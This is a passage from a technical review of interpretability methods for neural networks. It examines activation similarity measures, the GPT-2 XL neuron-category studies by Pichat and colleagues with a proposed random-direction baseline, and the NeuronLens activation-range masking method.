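The loss is small only if F_code is large wherever F_cat is large. Training a network to classify should therefore stretch its activation space near category boundaries, so that neighbouring inputs produce more distinct activation patterns there than in the middle of a category. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in people categorical perception.

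Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They generated a sequence of 31 images that changes from a 4 to a 9 and computed F_code in the last hidden layer. After training, F_code was highest around the point where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9. In theory, the peak can lie slightly to one side of the boundary, towards the category with the larger variance.

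Fisher information is hard to use in practice because it requires a model of the noise, and most trained networks always give the same activations for the same input. In this experiment the researchers added noise independently to each neuron, which made the calculation feasible. They also found that the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the patterns of neighbouring images was almost exactly proportional to F_code. This suggests the cosine distance could be a simpler substitute, but they tested it only in small classifiers with uncorrelated noise. In a language model with a few dominant neurons, it would first need the corrections described above.

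### Comparing whole networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare two networks or layers by how they arrange the same inputs. RSA computes the similarity of every pair of inputs in each network, as in the comparison with the monkey's visual cortex, and then correlates the two lists of similarities. CKA, in its linear form, centres every neuron, computes the dot product of every pair of patterns in each network, and takes the cosine between the two resulting matrices. Both can compare networks with different numbers of neurons, and CKA is unaffected by rotating either space. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two networks with nearly the same outputs need not have similar representations, so similar behaviour does not prove that they have the same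 neural categories. If two models in the family they study, which includes GPT-type language models, give exactly the same output probabilities, then under mild conditions their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This is no longer guaranteed if the probabilities are only nearly the same. In their construction, each input has a representation close to the vector of its correct answer, and the second model swaps the positions of the answer vectors and moves the input representations with them. As the answer vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers and the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero, yet no linear transformation turns one set of representations into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also observed dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed similarly well.

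### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do two patterns point the same way, regardless of strength? | Cosine similarity after centring | Centre on a broad sample, and standardise if a few neurons dominate |
| Are two patterns alike in strength as well? | Euclidean distance on standardised neurons | Noisy neurons have as much weight as informative ones |
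| How far apart are two patterns or centroids, relative to the usual spread? | Mahalanobis distance | Needs many more examples than neurons, or else shrinkage or projection |
| Does a neuron tend to be higher for one group than for another? | AUROC | Ignores how common the groups are and can miss differences in spread |
| How often would one confuse the groups? | Overlap | The error rate is half the overlap only for groups of equal size |
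| How much evidence does a value give about the group? | KL divergence | Depends on the direction of comparison and can be infinite |
| How well do two roughly normal groups separate, in one symmetric number? | Bhattacharyya distance | Needs good estimates of both covariance matrices |
| How far would one group's values have to move to match the other's? | Wasserstein distance | Changes with the scale of the neuron |
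| Do two groups of whole patterns differ in any way? | MMD | Depends on the kernel width |
| Does a label describe what activates a neuron? | Pearson correlation, intersection over union or area under the precision-recall curve | Sampling mostly top activations distorts the score |
| Where in a gradual series of inputs does the response change fastest? | Fisher information, or cosine distance between neighbours | Needs a noise model, or a check that the substitute works |
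| Do two networks arrange the same inputs alike? | RSA or CKA | Similar outputs do not settle the question |

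## Treating one neuron as one category: the GPT-2 XL studies

The simplest way to define a neural category is to pick one neuron and collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. This requires a large record of activations, but no labels or comparisons of whole activation patterns. OpenAI has published such a record for GPT-2 XL. In 2024, Pichat and colleagues used it to ask whether tokens that activate a neuron equally strongly have similar meanings, and whether the tokens that activate it most strongly are more alike than those that activate it less.

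### OpenAI's record of activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could explain what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to. They ran 64-token sequences through GPT-2 XL and stored the activations of all 307,200 neurons at every token. GPT-4 read the five sequences that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to words for movements of the feet, such as "ran", "kicked" and "tiptoed". GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

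Most explanations were poor. The mean score was 0.15, according to Pichat and colleagues, and scores fell in deeper layers. In its summary of the study, OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but says most of these neurons are not very interesting. A low score can mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed a simple pattern, or that the pattern has no short description. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low.

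Even a high score doesn't show that an explanation fits. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences, and only 64% of these activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the explanation. One neuron, which GPT-4 had linked to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Among the 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on these tests (the correlation was −0.1).

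The score can miss an explanation that is too broad because it uses only ten sequences, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random sequences, which is very unlikely.

Huang and colleagues also used a probe to combine the activations of several neurons, and measured how well this identified a concept using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. A single neuron whose explanation matched the concept scored 0.60, and a single random neuron scored 0.29. Groups of 16 neurons scored 0.73 when their explanations matched and 0.69 when they were chosen at random. The 16 random neurons therefore identified the concept better than the single matching neuron, which suggests that information about these concepts is spread over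 many neurons.

These results are evidence against defining a neuron's category by a short phrase. The inputs that activate a neuron could still share something that the phrase doesn't describe, and Pichat and colleagues tried to measure this without using the explanations.

### From core tokens to pairs

Pichat and colleagues studied only the feed-forward neurons of layers 0 and 1. For every neuron, their procedure was as follows:

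1. Take the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, called the core tokens.
2. Sort the core tokens by average activation and pair each one with the next. This gives 99 pairs.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two tokens in each pair.
4. Examine how the cosines relate to the activations.

Step 3 uses GPT-2 XL's static embeddings, which have 1,600 coordinates. As a check, Pichat and colleagues repeated the calculation with embedding models from Alibaba, Mixedbread and WhereIsAI. They trust the GPT-2 XL embeddings most, partly because the core tokens are GPT-2 XL tokens and other models may split text differently.

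In this procedure, the activation depends on the neuron, but the cosine similarity is computed from token embeddings, which the model looks up before any neuron has processed them. A high cosine therefore means that two tokens were already similar when they entered the network, but the neuron may still respond to something that two tokens share even when their cosine is low.

### Tokens with equal activations

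The list of core tokens for neuron 113 in layer 1, for example, includes "alcohol", "whiskey", "tobacco", "caramel" and "vanilla", but also "Finland", "Croatia" and "Hungary". The two groups are mixed in the ranking, where "Denmark", "vanilla" and "Switzerland" are next to each other with activations of about 2.25.

The mean cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens in the ranking, over all neurons, was 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. Pichat and colleagues call these values low because they are below 0.5, and conclude that tokens with similar activations do not tend to have similar meanings. But 0.5 is an arbitrary cutoff. Even unrelated tokens have a fairly high cosine similarity if all embeddings share a large common component, and the study does not report the average for random pairs. The means were between 0.53 and 0.59 with the other three embedding models, so the same cutoff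 would have suggested the opposite conclusion.

Pichat and colleagues also looked for sudden breaks in meaning, which they identified as pairs with unusually low cosines. By a standard rule for outliers, there were only about 0.15 such pairs per neuron, fewer than the roughly 0.35 expected among 99 values from a normal distribution. They concede that the effect is marginal by this measure. They then used a looser definition that counts every pair in the bottom tenth of the neuron's own range of cosines. About 5% of pairs qualified, which they compared with an expected value of 1%. However, the pair with the lowest cosine always qualifies, and one pair out of 99 is about 1%. The expected value is therefore the smallest share the definition allows, and almost any set of cosines would exceed it.

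Another test covered only neighbours whose activations are equal to two decimal places. Such ties involve on average 47 of the 100 core tokens in layer 0 and 35 in layer 1. In every neuron, the mean cosine of the tied pairs was below the third quartile, the value that a quarter of the neuron's pairs exceed. This is weak evidence, because the mean of a random selection of pairs would usually be below it too. Comparing the means is more informative. Tied pairs had a mean cosine of 0.375 in layer 0 and 0.406 in layer 1, against 0.38 and 0.42 for all neighbours, so tied tokens were no more alike than neighbours in general.

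The data are also precise to only about two decimal places. According to OpenAI's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the researchers computed the activations with a slightly different activation function from GPT-2's own, which caused a median error of 0.009 in GPT-2 small.

The study shows that tokens with nearly the same activation often differ in meaning. It does not show whether closeness in activation matters, because it does not compare pairs of neighbouring core tokens with pairs that are far apart in the ranking, say by 50 places.

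Two tokens can have something in common even when their cosine is low. For neuron 16 in layer 0, the pairs that the study lists as outliers include verbs, such as "generates", "listens", "opens" and "Takes", and the beginnings of verbs, such as "delet", "adop", "convin" and "overwhel". The neuron may well respond to verbs, even though the embeddings in these pairs are dissimilar.

Other categories cannot appear in the embeddings. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, and one that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Comparing the embeddings of that neuron's core tokens would not show that they follow a token containing a comma.

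### Categorical convergence

A month later, Pichat and colleagues used the same pairs to show that similarity depends on how high the activations are, an effect they called categorical convergence. On average, the cosine between neighbours hardly changes over the 40 lowest-ranked core tokens, rises faster over the next 40 and climbs steeply over the top 20, reaching 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

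For each neuron, they also compared the 21 pairs with the lowest activations to the 21 pairs with the highest. The table shows the results of this comparison, and of a linear regression of cosine on activation, for GPT-2 XL's embeddings.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine of the lowest 21 pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Mean cosine of the highest 21 pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Neurons in which the highest pairs are more similar on average | 76% | 82% |
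| Neurons in which the difference is individually significant | 30% | 37% |
| Mean Cliff's delta | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| Neurons with a positive regression slope | 80% | 85% |
| Neurons with a significant regression | 34% | 45% |

Cliff's delta is the probability that a random pair from the low group has a higher cosine than a random pair from the high group, minus the probability of the reverse. Values of −0.17 and −0.21 correspond to AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.605, where chance is 0.5.

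Many neurons therefore show the effect, but it is weak in each one. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because only about 5% of neurons would show a significant difference by chance, or somewhat more since consecutive pairs share a token. Very dissimilar pairs also become rarer as activation rises. In layer 0, the quarter of pairs with the lowest activations contained 34% of these dissimilar pairs, and the quarter with the highest contained 14%. With the other three embedding models, cosine rises less, by 0.03 to 0.045, but it still rises in 81 to 84% of neurons.

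Pichat and colleagues also tested whether the share of neurons with a positive slope differed from 50%, and found a highly significant difference. But this test treats the 6,400 neurons of a layer as independent evidence. They all receive input from the same embeddings, so a property of the embeddings that favours positive slopes could affect thousands of neurons at once.

### Sub-categories from the previous layer

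Pichat and colleagues propose an explanation based on the weighted sum Σ w_j · x_j + a that a neuron computes. They treat each input x_j as a category from a neuron in the previous layer. A token with a moderate activation usually belongs to just one of these sub-categories, so its neighbours in the activation ranking often belong to a different one. Neuron 113, for example, might combine a sub-category for alcohol, tobacco and sweets with one for European countries. To reach a very high activation, a token has to belong to several sub-categories at once. Few meanings fit several sub-categories, so the tokens with the highest activations are more alike. Pichat and colleagues regard these tokens as something like the neuron's prototypes.

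Their later paper, *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2024), develops this account by identifying three factors that determine which tokens enter a neuron's category. Priming means that a token with a high activation in one neuron is more likely to have a high activation in the neurons that neuron feeds into. Attention means that inputs with larger weights contribute more. Phasing means that a token is especially likely to activate a neuron if it activates several of the neuron's inputs together. If the weights are positive, all three follow from the formula for a weighted sum. The empirical question is how the resulting categories differ in meaning from the ones they came from.

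In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) study "clipping", in which a neuron in layer 1 picks out part of the category of a neuron in layer 0. For each layer-1 neuron, they looked at the ten layer-0 neurons with the strongest connections to it. A core token of the layer-0 neuron counts as "taken" if it is also a core token of the layer-1 neuron, and as "left" otherwise. Only 9,007 of the 64,000 possible pairs of neurons had at least six taken tokens and six left tokens. In these pairs, the mean cosine similarity between taken tokens was 0.537.

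Pichat and colleagues tested whether taken and left tokens occupy different parts of the embedding space by running a principal component analysis on a neuron's 100 core tokens, with the 1,600 embedding coordinates as variables. They included the "taken" and "left" labels as variables too, with extra weight so that one axis would reflect them. With 16 times as many coordinates as tokens, some axis would separate even random labels, so a separation on this axis is only weak evidence that the two groups differ. They call for caution, and they also ran an analysis that doesn't use the labels.

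The account of convergence is also incomplete. A weighted sum can be large because several terms are moderately large or because one term is very large, and the token belongs to several sub-categories only in the first case. Counting the large terms for tokens at the top and bottom of the list could show which case is more common.

Convergence also appears in layer 0, which is a more serious difficulty. No layer of neurons precedes it, so its neurons cannot inherit sub-categories from earlier ones. They receive the token's embedding, its position and the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The coordinates of the embedding could play the role of sub-categories in layer 0, but then convergence might follow from the geometry of the embeddings alone.

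### What a random direction would show

The following argument is a calculation, not a published result. It ignores context for now and assumes that a neuron's activation rises with the projection of a token's embedding onto some direction w, which is a reasonable simplification for early layers. OpenAI's documentation for the dataset defines the weight between a token and a neuron as a projection of this kind, after rescaling the coordinates.

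Let u and v be the embeddings of two tokens, and let u, v and w all have length 1. We can split each embedding into a part along w and a remainder at right angles to it:

u = a·w + r

v = b·w + s

The cosine between the tokens is then

cos(u, v) = a·b + r·s

If the remainders r and s are unrelated, their product averages zero and the expected cosine is a·b. Tokens with high activations have large values of a and b, so they are more similar to each other on average than tokens with lower activations. This is true for any direction w, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

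The formula also explains why tokens with equal activations can be unrelated. The expected cosine depends on how large the projections are, not on how close they are to each other. If a and b are both 0.1, the activations are identical but the expected cosine is only 0.01. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, the activations differ but the expected cosine is 0.12. We should therefore expect both of Pichat and colleagues' main findings, at least in direction, from a neuron with no coherent category.

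The observed rises of 0.053 and 0.066 are about 20 times larger than they would be if the embeddings were spread evenly over 1,600 dimensions. In that case, projections onto a random direction would have a standard deviation of 1/√1600, or 0.025. The top 100 of some 50,000 tokens would lie roughly 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a·b would be about 0.01 at most. On average it would rise by about 0.003, from 0.005 in the lowest 21 pairs to 0.008 in the highest 21.

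Real embeddings are unlikely to be so evenly spread, however. Words with related meanings form clusters, and some directions have much more variance than others. The remainders are then no longer unrelated, because tokens with high projections onto w also tend to have high projections onto directions that correlate with it. If the embeddings have a roughly normal distribution, the average rise for random directions is inversely proportional to the effective number of dimensions:

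k = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. If the variance is spread evenly across components, k is 1,600. If k were about 80, random directions would produce an average rise of about 0.05, close to what Pichat and colleagues observed in layer 0. If all embeddings share a large common component, k would have to be somewhat lower to produce the same rise. So geometry could explain anywhere from a twentieth of the effect to nearly all of it, depending on the shape of GPT-2 XL's embedding space.

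Comparing only neighbours in the ranking may inflate the effect further. The core tokens often include variants of one word, which presumably have similar embeddings. In neuron 113, "rye" has an activation of 1.44 and "Rye" has 1.55, with "Gentleman", "pubs" and "gluten" in between. Activations are usually further apart near the top of a list, so two variants separated by the same 0.11 may be neighbours there. The mean cosine between neighbours could therefore rise towards the top even if the tokens there were no more alike as a group. Comparing all pairs within the top 20 tokens would avoid this problem.

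A random-direction baseline would account for both effects. One draws a random direction in GPT-2 XL's embedding space, takes the 100 tokens with the largest projections onto it, sorts them, and compares the lowest and highest 21 pairs as before. Repeating this for several thousand directions shows how much convergence to expect from random directions. If the real neurons show clearly more convergence, the difference needs an explanation, such as jointly active sub-categories.

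Neither study of activation and similarity includes this baseline. Pichat and colleagues compare their results with equal splits, such as 25% of the outliers in each quarter of the activation range or positive slopes in 50% of neurons. Equal splits are the right expectation only if geometry has no influence. Their "control neurons" are individual examples from the same two layers and don't serve as controls.

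Two of their results count against a purely geometrical explanation. One is that convergence also appears with the other three embedding models. The formula applies to the space that contains the neuron's direction, and Alibaba's embeddings have no such direction. But words that are similar in one model's embeddings tend to be similar in another's, so some of the effect would carry over. Scoring the same random lists of tokens with the other models would show how much.

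The effect is also larger in layer 1, even though another round of attention and feed-forward processing has changed the vectors by then, which should weaken the link between a neuron's activation and the static embedding. This fits the idea that sub-categories accumulate from layer to layer, but two layers are too few to establish a trend.

The results on clipping need a baseline for the same reason. A taken token has a high activation in two neurons instead of one. If the two neurons respond to perpendicular directions, the expected cosine between two taken tokens is a·b + a′·b′, where a′ and b′ are the projections onto the second direction. Taken tokens should therefore generally be more alike than core tokens, even if both directions are random.

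Baselines of this kind have given surprising results elsewhere in interpretability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, common quality measures and automatic explanation scores were similar for the trained and random models.

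### Two layers and a hundred tokens

The studies cover 12,800 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 4%, all of them the closest to the embeddings. Pichat and colleagues wonder whether convergence becomes stronger with depth, but they can't test this with their data. The method is also less suitable for deeper layers, where neurons depend more on context. For example, one neuron in Bills and colleagues' catalogue responds to "together" only after "get". Its average activation for "together" combines the occurrences after "get" with all the others, and the static embedding of "together" is the same whether or not "get" comes before it.

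Restricting the analysis to 100 core tokens has a different drawback, because even the low-activation group comes from the top 0.2% of the vocabulary. Pichat and colleagues expect a comparison with tokens outside the core to show a much stronger contrast. They are probably right, but the geometrical argument also implies this, since tokens with projections near zero have an expected a·b near zero. A stronger contrast would therefore help decide between the two explanations only if it exceeded the contrast for random directions.

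No independent group appears to have replicated either finding. The papers on the three factors and on clipping come from the same group, and the clipping study again uses layers 0 and 1 and the 100 core tokens. Replicating the findings with a baseline would not be difficult, because GPT-2 XL and OpenAI's record of its activations are public.

Even if a baseline comparison showed that neuron 113's top tokens were more alike than those of a random direction, the rest of its list would still combine whiskey with Finland. *NeuronScope* (2026) drops the assumption that a neuron has one category. Its agents, language models with separate tasks, break the description of a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and cluster these by meaning. One neuron may then have a cluster for causal contexts and another for uses of a preposition. Pichat and colleagues have since looked for separate categories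 in different ranges of a neuron's activation.

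## Splitting one neuron into several categories by activation range

We could still distinguish a polysemantic neuron's different kinds of input if each kind produced a different level of activation. Neuron 1 in the running example responds to both fruit words and tool words. If the two are equally common, a value of 1.5 comes from a fruit word 98% of the time, and a value of 3.5 comes from a tool word 98% of the time. We could then assign each category an activation range, meaning an interval of the neuron's values. Lists of top activations can't reveal these ranges because they contain only the highest values.

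Researchers have studied the full distribution of activations for about a decade. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) divided each hidden unit's activations into 20 bins, with 5% of the values in each, and computed the mutual information between the bin and the context, which is how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the context. This method detects a category in the middle of a neuron's range as easily as one at the top. For neuron 1, the mutual information with the label is about 0.49 bits, where 1 bit would identify every word as fruit or tool. NeuralDivergence, a visualisation tool that Park, Hohman and Chau presented in 2019, plots activation distributions so that users can compare classes, layers and individual images by eye.

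La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) introduced clustered compositional explanations, a method for vision models that finds the ranges automatically. K-means first splits a neuron's values into a fixed number of groups without using the labels. A search then looks for a logical combination of labels, such as "A or B but not C", that describes each group. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of clustering ignores the shape of the underlying distributions. Their method, NeuronLens, starts from the labels.

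### How NeuronLens assigns ranges

In NeuronLens, "neuron" means a coordinate of the hidden state, usually in a layer near the output. Haider and colleagues tested versions of BERT and GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned to classify texts, and Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such training and instead saw a few examples in its prompt. The main datasets were AG-News (news stories on four topics), Emotions (short texts expressing six emotions) and DBPedia-14 (encyclopaedia entries of 14 types). The procedure is as follows:

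1. Run labelled texts through the model and record one activation pattern per text. In GPT-2 and Llama, this is the pattern at the last token, where the model is about to output the label.
2. For each class, rank the neurons by their mean absolute activation and keep the top 30% (Llama) or 50% (GPT-2 and BERT).
3. For each of these neurons, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over the texts of the class.
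4. Assign the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ to the class.
5. To test the range, set the neuron to zero whenever its value falls inside it, and leave the neuron alone otherwise.

The last step is called range masking. If the class's values are normally distributed, the range contains 98.8% of them. On GPT-2 and AG-News, widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on each side lowered accuracy on the target class from 0.90 to 0.61. Widening it further to 4.5 hardly changed accuracy on the target class but lowered accuracy on the other classes from 0.93 to 0.88.

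The ranking in step 2 ignores how a neuron responds to other classes. Haider and colleagues chose it because it suppressed the target class more than two alternatives did, one of which used a probe. But a neuron with a large value for every text will rank near the top for every class, even if it contains no information about any of them. This affects their evidence that neurons are polysemantic, since they count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% for more than one class. In GPT-2, the top neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. Some of these neurons may distinguish the two kinds of review by their level of activation, while others may have large values for all film reviews, or for any text.

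### Normal curves that overlap

Haider and colleagues claim that a neuron's values are roughly normally distributed within each class, and that the distributions for different classes overlap very little. These claims are independent. For example, if a neuron's values didn't depend on a text's topic, they could have an exactly normal distribution for every topic, but the distributions would all be identical.

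For the first claim, they report that the average skewness over all neurons in Llama is within 0.01 of zero, the value for a symmetric distribution. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average would also be zero if half the neurons were strongly skewed to the left and half equally skewed to the right. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, is between 3.2 and 4.0 depending on the dataset, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

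They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and that of a normal curve. They counted a neuron as practically normal if the gap was at most 0.1, because large samples of real data almost always fail tests for exact normality. Between 91% and nearly 100% of Llama's neurons met this threshold, depending on the dataset.

A threshold of 0.1 is very lenient. If we pool the fruit and tool words of the running example, the gap for neuron 1 is only about 0.02, so the mixture of two categories would easily count as one normal distribution. Even two equally large clumps of values four standard deviations apart would pass, with a gap of 0.099. This undermines Haider and colleagues' argument that the normality scores for GPT-2 would have revealed any class whose values formed disconnected clumps. Such a pair of clumps would have a kurtosis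 of about 1.7, so the reported averages do suggest that most neurons are not split in half like this, but they can't rule it out for individual neurons.

The claim about overlap matters more for the method. An appendix to the paper gives the overlap, computed from AUROC, for pairs of classes from the same dataset, and the table below summarizes the results.

| Model | Dataset | Comparisons with overlap below 25% | Comparisons with overlap above 50% |
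|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | 52% | 28% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56% | 26% |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67% | 20% |
| Llama | AG-News | 18% | 56% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4% | 76% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27% | 48% |

The paper's abstract uses the phrase "minimal overlap", which fairly describes BERT on DBPedia-14 and perhaps GPT-2 on the same dataset. It is wrong for Llama, where about half or more of the comparisons have an overlap above 50%. Llama is also the only one of the three models that was not fine-tuned on these labels. Training GPT-2 to output a class label rewards it directly for separating the classes at the position where Haider and colleagues record the activations, so some of the separation in the fine-tuned models may come from that training.

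In GPT-2's early layers, the distributions for different classes largely overlap. They begin to separate into distinct curves around layers 5 and 6 of 12, and move further apart in later layers.

Haider and colleagues also read texts from different parts of a neuron's activation range. For neuron 1525 in Llama, which they associate with science and technology news, stories near the mean are about computer chips. Stories near the upper boundary have a business angle, such as subscription prices for wireless internet, and those near the lower boundary include one about mice that could run marathons. The pattern is suggestive, but a language model picked out the themes after being given the class labels and the part of the range each text came from, and it could have found a hint of business in many technology stories.

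### Erasing one class

If a range belongs to a class, masking it should stop the model from recognising that class and leave its recognition of other classes unchanged. Haider and colleagues compared range masking with whole-neuron masking, which sets the same neurons to zero for every input. The table shows how far accuracy fell.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
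|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.103 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| Llama, AG-News | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
| Llama, Emotions | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.594 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

Both kinds of masking suppress the target class about equally, and range masking does less damage to the other classes in every row. The remaining damage is small in GPT-2 but severe in Llama, where masking the ranges of one type of encyclopaedia entry makes the model misclassify about two thirds of the entries of other types. In BERT, neither method reduces accuracy on the other classes, but accuracy on the target class falls by less than 0.3.

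Masking a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron helps more when the overlap in the previous table is lower. In GPT-2, range masking does 10% as much damage to other classes as whole-neuron masking on DBPedia-14, where overlap is lowest, and 41% and 43% as much on AG-News and Emotions. In Llama, it does 73% as much on DBPedia-14 and AG-News and 85% as much on Emotions, where overlap is highest.

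Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage. On AG-News, the probability GPT-2 gave the correct answer on non-targeted classes fell by 0.223 with range masking and 0.163 with whole-neuron masking. Most of the difference comes from the runs that targeted the fourth class, science and technology, where the falls were 0.510 and 0.037. Zeroing a neuron for only some texts can evidently disrupt a model's predictions more than zeroing it for all of them.

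Range masking also harms Llama's general abilities less than masking whole neurons does. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On Wikipedia text, Llama's perplexity was 7.0 without masking, 8.0 with the AG-News ranges masked and 12.8 with the whole neurons masked. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at 0.53 with range masking but fell to 0.51 with whole-neuron masking. This is probably because the ranges come from the last token of a classification prompt, and many activations on ordinary text lie outside them. If so, the low perplexity does not show that the ranges isolate a topic.

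Haider and colleagues found similar results with other labels and with SAE features. They sorted passages by the word or punctuation mark that came next, then masked the activation ranges for exclamation marks in Llama. Accuracy fell by 0.42 on exclamation marks and by 0.18 on full stops and question marks. When they masked whole neurons, it fell by 0.38 and 0.59. In Gemma-2-2B, they used an SAE with about 16,000 features. Masking ranges of its features raised perplexity by 1.0, compared with 9.5 for masking whole features, but the damage to other classes was only slightly lower (0.140 compared with 0.169).

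Range masking does less damage to other classes than whole-neuron masking, which is evidence that the classes have different distributions. If we shuffled the labels, each range would be fitted to a random mixture of texts and would contain nearly all of them, so the two kinds of masking would be almost the same. The smaller damage is weaker evidence that each class has a range of its own, because range masking changes a neuron only when its value falls inside the range, and this is itself a weak test of whether the text belongs to the target class. We could get an even better result by training a classifier to recognise the target class and zeroing whole neurons only when it did. Other classes would hardly suffer, but we would learn nothing about ranges from this.

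### What a range contains

Masking a range damages other classes, as the running example shows. Neuron 1 has a mean activation of 2.0 for fruit words and 3.0 for tool words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The fruit range runs from 0.75 to 3.25, so masking it would zero the neuron for nearly all fruit words but also for 69% of tool words.

In general, if two classes have equal standard deviations and their means are D standard deviations apart, the share of one class inside the range of the other is

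Φ(2.5 − D) − Φ(−2.5 − D)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives some values.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Overlap of the curves | Share of tool words inside the fruit range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 93% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 69% |
| 2.3 | 25% | 58% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 31% |
| 4.1 | 4% | 5% |

To keep the share of tool words below 5%, the means must be about 4.1 standard deviations apart. An overlap of 25%, the upper limit of the lowest group in Haider and colleagues' table, is far too high, because 58% of the other class would still fall inside the range. The range extends far into the tails of its own class, where the other class may be much more common.

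The ranges also overlap. The tool range runs from 1.75 to 4.25, so values between 1.75 and 3.25 belong to both ranges. About 69% of the words of each kind have values in this overlap, so most words would belong to both neural categories.

Narrowing the range to one standard deviation on each side of the mean would include only 16% of tool words, but also only 68% of fruit words. Assigning everything below the midpoint of 2.5 to fruit would be better, because it includes 84% of fruit words and the same 16% of tool words. NeuronLens can't produce this boundary because it computes each range from one class alone. When only two classes matter, a cutoff based on both will usually be better than a symmetric range. With fourteen classes on one neuron, there may be no good set of boundaries.

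The effect adds up over many neurons. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 neurons in its hidden state, so the top 30% is about 920. If all of these were like neuron 1, masking the fruit ranges would still zero about 640 of the 920 for a typical tool word, so the intervention would be poorly targeted.

Haider and colleagues concede in their limitations section that the distributions partly overlap and that NeuronLens can't completely disentangle a neuron's concepts. They also tried a gentler intervention, adaptive dampening, which multiplies a value x inside the range by

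0.5 · |x − μ| / 2.5σ

This factor is zero at the mean of the target class and rises to 0.5 at the edges of the range, where values are more likely to come from other classes. With Llama on DBPedia-14, accuracy on other classes fell by 0.19 on average over the 14 classes, compared with 0.66 for zeroing. But accuracy on the target class also fell less, by an average of 0.69 instead of 0.99.

A model can classify accurately even when each neuron's activations overlap between categories, because it combines many neurons. If four independent neurons each separate fruit from tools by two standard deviations, the four combined separate them by four standard deviations, which reduces the overlap from 32% to about 5%. In the same way, GPT-2 classifies about 95% of the AG-News texts correctly, even though half of the comparisons in the overlap table show more than 50% overlap.

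### Activation dispersion

Pichat and colleagues reversed the approach by first grouping related tokens and then checking whether each group falls within one range of a neuron's activation values. They used the same GPT-2 XL data and measure of relatedness as in their earlier studies.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues had shown in their study of clipping that a neuron in layer 1 picks out part of the category of a neuron in layer 0. Their follow-up, *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (2025), examined where the selected tokens lie in the activation ranking. The tokens are spread out, with unselected tokens in between, whereas they would be next to each other if activation ranges defined the sub-categories. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* calls this spread categorical activation dispersion and reports it for the rankings of both the earlier and the later neuron.

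The result for the earlier neuron makes sense given how a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 adds the activations of neurons A and B and responds to tokens with a total above 2.8. Take four invented tokens with activations (A, B) of (2.0, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5), (1.2, 0.3) and (1.0, 2.2). Their totals are 2.5, 3.0, 1.5 and 3.2, so the later neuron responds only to the second and fourth tokens, which have activations of 1.5 and 1.0 in neuron A. Because the response also depends on neuron B, no range of neuron A contains exactly these two tokens. Any range that includes 1.0 and 1.5 also includes the third token's 1.2.

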